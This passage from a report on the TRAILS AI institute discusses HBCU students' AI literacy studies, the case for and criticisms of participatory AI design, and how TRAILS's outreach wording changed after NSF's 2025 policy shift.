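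They do not name the university, but describe it as a public research HBCU in the mid-Atlantic region. Since all the authors work at Morgan State, it is almost certainly theirs. The 28 students were 11 undergraduates, 10 master's students and 7 doctoral students, from subjects including nursing, business and computer science. Each interview lasted about half an hour and covered four dimensions of AI literacy:

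- **Conceptual understanding** is knowing what AI is and how it works. Students mostly described AI as an assistant that saves time. Few could explain the technology, and an MBA student admitted, "I don't really know the back end."
- **Application skills** are the ability to use AI for real tasks. Students used it to improve essays, draft emails and prepare job applications, and one whose first language is not English found that it helped him express himself. Some relied on it too much. A master's student in computing sometimes copied code from ChatGPT without fully understanding it.
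- **Ethical awareness** covers issues such as plagiarism, bias and privacy. Students worried about all three but often did not know what the rules were. A nursing student felt guilty about using ChatGPT because she could not tell whether it counted as cheating.
- **Critical reflection** is thinking about what AI does to education and society. Students feared losing the habit of reasoning for themselves. They also pointed out that some classmates could pay for better AI tools, or had faster internet and newer devices.

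The complaints about rules are relevant to the policy Byrne described, which lets each professor decide. That policy makes sense because courses differ, and a programming professor may want students to use AI while a writing professor may not. But a student who takes five courses has to learn five sets of rules, and several interviewed students wanted a single university policy or a workshop at the start of term. A default rule with exceptions would solve much of this problem. According to TRAILS, Stanford's default is that students should treat help from AI like help from another person unless the instructor says otherwise.

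#### How far the interviews can be trusted

Bista and colleagues chose these students because they taught AI to local school pupils as peer educators in MetaZone. All of them had used AI tools, so the study doesn't cover students who avoid AI. It also can't be used to estimate what share of Morgan State students hold any of these views.

These students had weak technical knowledge even though they teach AI and probably know more about it than their classmates do. The average student may understand even less. MetaZone could make sure that its student teachers can explain how a chatbot works before they go into schools.

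The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether HBCU students differ from others. Worries about cheating and unclear rules are common at many universities. The interviewers asked students to describe their knowledge but did not test it, so someone who says "I don't know how it works" may be modest.

Individual quotations from the study need some caution. The researchers used ChatGPT to help sort the interviews into themes, though they checked its output against the transcripts and made the final decisions themselves. In a few places, they also credit the same words to different people. For example, they attribute the remark that AI is "like an assistant" to a journalism student in their summary of themes and to a curriculum student in the main text. The broad findings should still hold because they rest on many similar remarks, but it would be unwise to use the study to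 compare groups, such as computing students and everyone else.

Parris Haynes, a Morgan State philosophy student who was not in the study, set a firmer limit on his use of AI than most of the students who were. He told States Newsroom, in the same article as Byrne, that he used AI to organise work for classes like chemistry but would not use it for philosophy. Even if it could write a convincing paper, he said, "it's robbing me of the joy of doing it."

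### A survey at another HBCU

Hasan and Mostafa (2026), in *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty*, surveyed 119 students and 14 faculty members in statistics and data science at North Carolina A&T during the 2024–25 academic year. About 36% of the students used AI tools in their courses frequently or very frequently, and another 36% used them occasionally. About 16% never used them, a group missing from the Morgan State interviews.

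Of the students, 90% favoured learning to use AI for data science careers, but only 41% felt confident explaining an AI tool's output, even though they were studying data. Nearly 70% had run into errors or bias at least occasionally, and the students' main worry about AI in education was relying on it too much. These results match the interviews fairly well. Low confidence is not necessarily a bad sign, because students who doubt an AI-generated analysis may be more likely to check it before handing it in.

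The students in this survey were volunteers from one set of courses, so, like the 28 peer educators, they do not represent HBCU students in general. AI use may also have changed since the survey. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) reported that more than 80% of students in a newer survey by American University's Kogod business school had used AI for academic work in the previous six months. At North Carolina A&T, about 84% had used it in their courses at least rarely. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but nothing in the figures suggests that these HBCU students were slower to take up AI.

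The 14 professors in Hasan and Mostafa viewed AI favourably, but they rated their own skill with it as limited and did not use it much in class. The sample is too small to generalise from, but if other departments are similar, professors will need training before they can give students the additional guidance they want.

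## Why does TRAILS say that AI needs under-represented communities, and does the argument hold?

TRAILS argues that people will not trust AI unless those it affects help to design and govern it, especially communities that developers have usually left out. The evidence supports the weaker claim that participation can improve an AI system if participants have the power to change decisions. But people often use systems they had no part in designing, and taking part can make them trust a system more even if it has not improved. Since 2023, TRAILS has replaced some references to marginalised communities with "all Americans", although its funding has continued.

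### The argument

The federal summary of the award, reproduced by HigherGov, contains the fullest version of the argument:

1. Developers build AI systems in ways that the public cannot see or understand.
2. These systems can cause harm, particularly to communities that had no part in developing them.
3. People therefore distrust AI and will adopt it more slowly.
4. So developers need to include the groups that AI helps or harms.

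TRAILS has also put the conclusion more strongly, writing on its mission page (in a copy from November 2024) that AI systems can have "no trust or accountability" unless a wide range of people take part.

Companies develop most AI out of public view, but this alone does not make people distrust it. Few airline passengers could explain how an autopilot works, yet they fly because planes have a good safety record and regulators inspect them. Independent checks can give people a reason to rely on a system they don't understand.

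There is good evidence that AI harms some groups more than others. *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All*, by Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman in Issues in Science and Technology, describes false arrests of Black people after facial recognition errors, and cities that use the technology to watch residents of public housing. Including these groups in design would help more with some of these harms than with others. If a system misidentifies Black faces because developers tested it mostly on white ones, Black testers might well catch the fault. But if a city uses an accurate system to watch public housing, the residents need the power to stop it. New York officials concluded that even accurate facial recognition in schools would violate civil rights, and the state legislature banned its use in schools.

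The claim about adoption is the weakest. Daumé told TRAILS in 2025 that people who don't see what they care about reflected in AI are "not going to trust it" and then won't want to use it. But most students in the North Carolina A&T survey used AI in their courses, and fewer than half felt confident explaining its output. Students may use a tool to save time even if they don't trust it.

Some distrust is also justified, so faster adoption is not always a good goal. Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, warn that official measures of trustworthiness may reflect a privileged point of view and miss marginalised people's legitimate reasons for distrust. For example, an auditor might approve a benefits-fraud detector because it is accurate. Claimants might still fear it because the agency stops their payments as soon as the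 software flags them, before anyone checks the case. The auditor could learn about this problem by asking claimants.

The best reason for participation is that affected people know things that developers do not. Parthasarathy and Katzman give the example of One Laptop per Child, which supplied computers to children in low-income families around the world. The computers broke often, relied on unreliable electricity, and did little for local educational goals.

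They contrast it with a project in Pittsburgh, where computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University went to community meetings and heard residents complain about pollution from a factory. The residents had struggled to get officials' attention because they had no suitable data. The researchers and residents built a system that combined residents' reports of smells, video of the smokestacks, and air-quality and wind readings. The Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to review the factory's compliance, and within a year its parent company announced that the factory would close. The company may have had other reasons for closing it, but the residents clearly shaped what the researchers built.

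These cases show that participation can help, but not that trust is impossible without it.

### More trustworthy, or only more trusted?

Katie Shilton leads TRAILS's work on participatory design. *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, by Magaña Arango and Shilton, reviews 95 participatory AI projects from around the world and describes the relationship between participation and trustworthiness as "complex and unproven". TRAILS makes a much stronger claim, that there is no trust without participation.

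They point out that one activity can affect both trust and trustworthiness. When residents help choose training data, they learn why the developers picked it, which may raise their trust. The developers learn whether the data suits the local situation, which may make the system more trustworthy.

In one of the projects, WeBuildAI, volunteers and researchers designed an algorithm to match food donations with recipients. Participants scored how much each factor should count, then chose the resulting model closest to their beliefs. They had to weigh efficiency against fairness, so their choices directly affected who got the food.

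Magaña Arango and Shilton describe how participation could build trust and trustworthiness, but they did not measure whether the systems became more reliable. They also warn that participation is an inefficient way to build trust, because it mainly reaches those who take part. Suppose 20 residents spend six months improving a city's housing chatbot. They may come to trust it, but the rest of the city won't have shared that experience. But if they get its wrong answers fixed, everyone who uses it benefits. This is a reason to judge participation mainly by its effect on the system.

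The risk is that developers use participation to win people over. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found 16 organisations that encouraged participation to increase public understanding and trust. One of them, Data & Society, reasoned that "people trust processes they understand and influence". That is fine if the influence is real, but a developer could hold friendly workshops, change nothing, and still leave people more confident in the product. Those workshops would do harm by Daumé's standard, which is that trust should match trustworthiness.

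A good study would therefore measure the system as well as people's opinions of it. Researchers could count the chatbot's errors before and after the changes residents asked for, and check whether trust rose or fell with the chatbot's accuracy. If residents found serious faults that the developers didn't fix, their trust ought to fall.

### Three kinds of inclusion

TRAILS can include under-represented communities by making an HBCU a partner, having the HBCU's staff and students do the research, or giving residents a say in decisions. TRAILS's seed projects show that each can happen without the others.

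| Who is included | Example | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|
| An HBCU, as a partner institution | Morgan State was a partner when TRAILS awarded the first seed grants in January 2024 | Morgan State researchers, who were on none of the eight teams |
| HBCU staff, as researchers | Four Morgan State researchers joined the project on feedback for music, art and PE teachers | Pupils and parents, who had no announced role in the design |
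| Local people, with a say in decisions | A local non-profit spent ten months helping to design the 2024 Tech on the Block pilot | Morgan State, which joined the project later |

Morgan State's 6% of the budget pays for the first two kinds of inclusion but does not guarantee the third. Its researchers may know more about Black communities in Baltimore than most computer scientists do, and residents may be more willing to talk to them. But a professor cannot speak for a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with AI, even if the two of them grew up on the same street.

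In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction between inclusion and participation, since a person can belong to a group without ever voting, writing or acting in it. The paper adds that every invitation leaves some people out, usually those who are worst off, have low literacy, or lack spare time or the right contacts. For example, a Saturday workshop on campus would miss parents who work at weekends.

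The institute's figures do not distinguish between these kinds of inclusion. In *Outreach*, TRAILS claims to have increased its engagement with stakeholder communities by 73% in two years, and to have made parents, emergency managers and visual artists "active contributors to research". It gives no starting number. It also does not explain what counts as engagement, so the figure could rise even if participants had not changed any decisions.

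### Criticisms of participatory AI

The best-known criticism is that organisations use participation to make their existing plans look legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They divide participation into work, consultation and justice:

- People do work for AI whenever they label images, correct a system's mistakes or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They often do it without pay, or without knowing that they are helping to train a system.
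- In consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project, but may ignore the answers.
- Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. The authors doubt that companies can do this well.

They recommend asking for consent and offering pay, designing each consultation for its setting, and making long-term partnerships genuine. By these standards, Tech on the Block is better than most projects because its partners worked together for months. But the surveys and interviews that the researchers asked families to do are also work.

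Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation conflicts with scale. A company wants to sell the same product in many places at little extra cost, while a partnership takes time and money in each new place. Parents in Prince George's County might help design a good school chatbot, for instance, but their advice may not suit a school in rural Alaska.

Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, support participation but use its history to show how it can go wrong. British colonial officials in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs, which gave their rule an appearance of consent. In the 1970s and 1980s, large US companies involved office workers in design to get better products at lower cost, whether or not the workers gained anything. AI companies could similarly take African language data that volunteers share for translation and use it to build profitable products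 that do little for the speakers.

They also argue that participation cannot replace democratic government. A workshop could help police choose a less biased system, but elected representatives should decide whether the police have such a system at all. TRAILS's research on governance is useful here because it covers public policy as well as design.

Another problem is that participatory AI has no agreed definition. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) concluded that the field lacks "a shared ethos or set of principles". As a result, a company that runs one focus group can use the same label as a charity whose members control the whole project.

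### Replies and newer studies

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) answers the objection about scale. It tested a system built by combining AI models from many contributors. Contributors compared the system with their own models on the goals they had been pursuing, and outside evaluators compared responses without knowing which system produced them. The combined system did substantially better in both tests, so adding participants can improve a large system. But the contributors already had their own models and data, which most residents do not, so the study does little to answer Sloane's point about the cost of long-term partnerships.

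Other researchers reply that participation can save money. *Participatory AI* (2025) presents case studies in the Scandinavian tradition, which began in the 1970s with workers and unions who wanted a say over workplace technology. In a project called Wikinsert, participants rejected automation early on, so the developers avoided building features that nobody wanted, which is a good sign that participants had real influence. But in another case, participants helped identify the problem and design the interface, while the researchers alone chose the AI methods. Case studies also can't show whether participation saves money on average.

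In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) examined the stages at which people take part in projects, using a catalogue of 131 projects that builds on the 95 that Magaña Arango and Shilton collected. People helped define the problem in 85 of the projects and took part in governance in 72, but they helped train models in only 16 and develop them in 9. This pattern is not necessarily bad, because residents who help define the problem can still say that they don't want the system, while those who join during training can usually only adjust it.

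The catalogue does not show how common participation-washing is, because Mushkani left out projects with no documented way for participants to influence decisions. He also searched mainly in English and German, so he probably missed many local projects elsewhere.

Even well-documented projects often fail to show what participants changed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) examines an urban design project that used community workshops and interviews to build an image-generating system. The project's records explain how it used people's ratings but do not connect any comment to a specific change. The paper proposes a ledger of what participants contributed and what happened as a result. If a resident objected that the generated parks had no benches, for example, the ledger could show whether the developers changed the system.

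### TRAILS's project on measuring success

TRAILS is funding its own attempt to judge participatory AI. In March 2026, Shilton and María Isabel Magaña received one of the institute's Broader Impact Awards for the project "Exemplars of Participatory AI Success". According to the University of Maryland, they will create measures of success, use them to evaluate projects from the TRAILS database and other NSF-funded AI institutes, and publish case studies. The university did not say what the measures will be or when to expect results.

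The project is small, but it could fill an important gap. Birhane and colleagues warn that many benefits of participation, such as confidence and new relationships, are gradual and hard to count, so a crude cost-benefit analysis could make good projects look wasteful. That concern is fair, but researchers who measure only how participants feel could rate a pleasant but useless workshop as a success. At a minimum, they should measure which decisions participants changed and whether the system then worked better for the people it affects.

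The title is slightly worrying, because a collection of "exemplars" may leave out failures. Sloane and colleagues proposed a database of failed participation for this reason. Other researchers might learn more from a project that residents abandoned after two meetings than from another success story.

### How the wording changed

At the launch in 2023, Daumé told the University of Maryland that TRAILS would educate, recruit and support communities "whose voices are often not recognized in mainstream AI development". The newer About text uses almost the same verbs, but the stated aim is now to create "equal opportunities for all Americans to shape and benefit from AI". TRAILS's *About*, hosted on George Washington University's site, has the newer text, while other pages on the site kept the older wording.

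| Date | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | University of Maryland, launch announcement | "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized" |
| November 2024 (copy) | TRAILS, mission page | "Centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI" |
| December 2025 (copy) | TRAILS, About page | "equal opportunities for all Americans" |
| January 2026 (copy) | TRAILS, George Washington site | "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized" |
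| February 2026 (copy) | Morgan State University, department page | "Center voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI" |
| April 2026 (copy) | TRAILS, George Washington site | "equal opportunities for all Americans" |
| July 2026 (copy) | TRAILS, George Washington site | "Centering voices that have been marginalized in mainstream AI" |
| August 2026 (copy) | TRAILS, home page | "input and feedback from communities" |

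The dates marked "copy" show when someone stored the page, not when TRAILS edited it, so the "all Americans" text could have gone up well before December 2025. The older text on the other sites may be deliberate, or nobody may have updated it.

If AI harms some groups more than others, developers especially need to hear from the groups it harms most. A panel of 20 Americans chosen at random would include about three Black people on average, and perhaps nobody who had been wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The newer wording no longer commits TRAILS to seeking out the people most at risk, although a project open to everyone can still do so.

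#### Federal policy

The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) reports that NSF used to consider how well a project could draw under-represented groups into science. But on 18 April 2025, NSF announced that efforts to broaden participation "must aim to create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and should not favour some groups over others. The National Science Foundation's *Updates on priorities* (2025) applies this guidance to all current and future awards, including TRAILS.

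The newer TRAILS wording closely resembles NSF's, and its earliest dated copy is from eight months after the NSF statement. The two may be connected, but TRAILS does not appear to have explained the change publicly. NSF says it has no list of words to avoid.

The policy still leaves room for much of Morgan State's role. In answer to a question about working with minority-serving institutions, which include HBCUs, the National Science Foundation calls partnerships among different types of universities a top priority. Researchers may also aim outreach at a particular area or income level, as long as they do not indirectly favour or exclude people by a protected characteristic such as race. A camp for Baltimore teenagers could therefore qualify, but one open only to Black teenagers would not.

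#### Effects on funding and projects

There is no sign that TRAILS lost its federal money. More than 40 other research grants and contracts at the University of Maryland, worth about $12 million, lost funding, according to CBS News' *$12 million in research grants, contracts at University of Maryland*. The university's president said the Trump administration was using "a filter of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) to cancel, pause or delay funding. But HigherGov still listed the TRAILS award as ongoing in September 2025, with the original end date and most of the $20 million committed. Its summary of the award still included the aim of helping "historically marginalized and minoritized groups". TRAILS announced new grants in March and August 2026.

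The projects' subjects have not changed much either. The March 2026 awards included Elizabeth Morgan's work with families of children in special education. The University of Maryland wrote that the communities most affected by AI should have a voice in shaping it. In August, TRAILS said the public health certificate would prepare "a more diverse workforce".

In 2026, Tech on the Block began admitting boys and giving priority to local children. Both changes fit NSF's guidance, which requires outreach to be open to everyone but allows a geographic focus. The organisers may have made them for other reasons, such as demand from families with sons.
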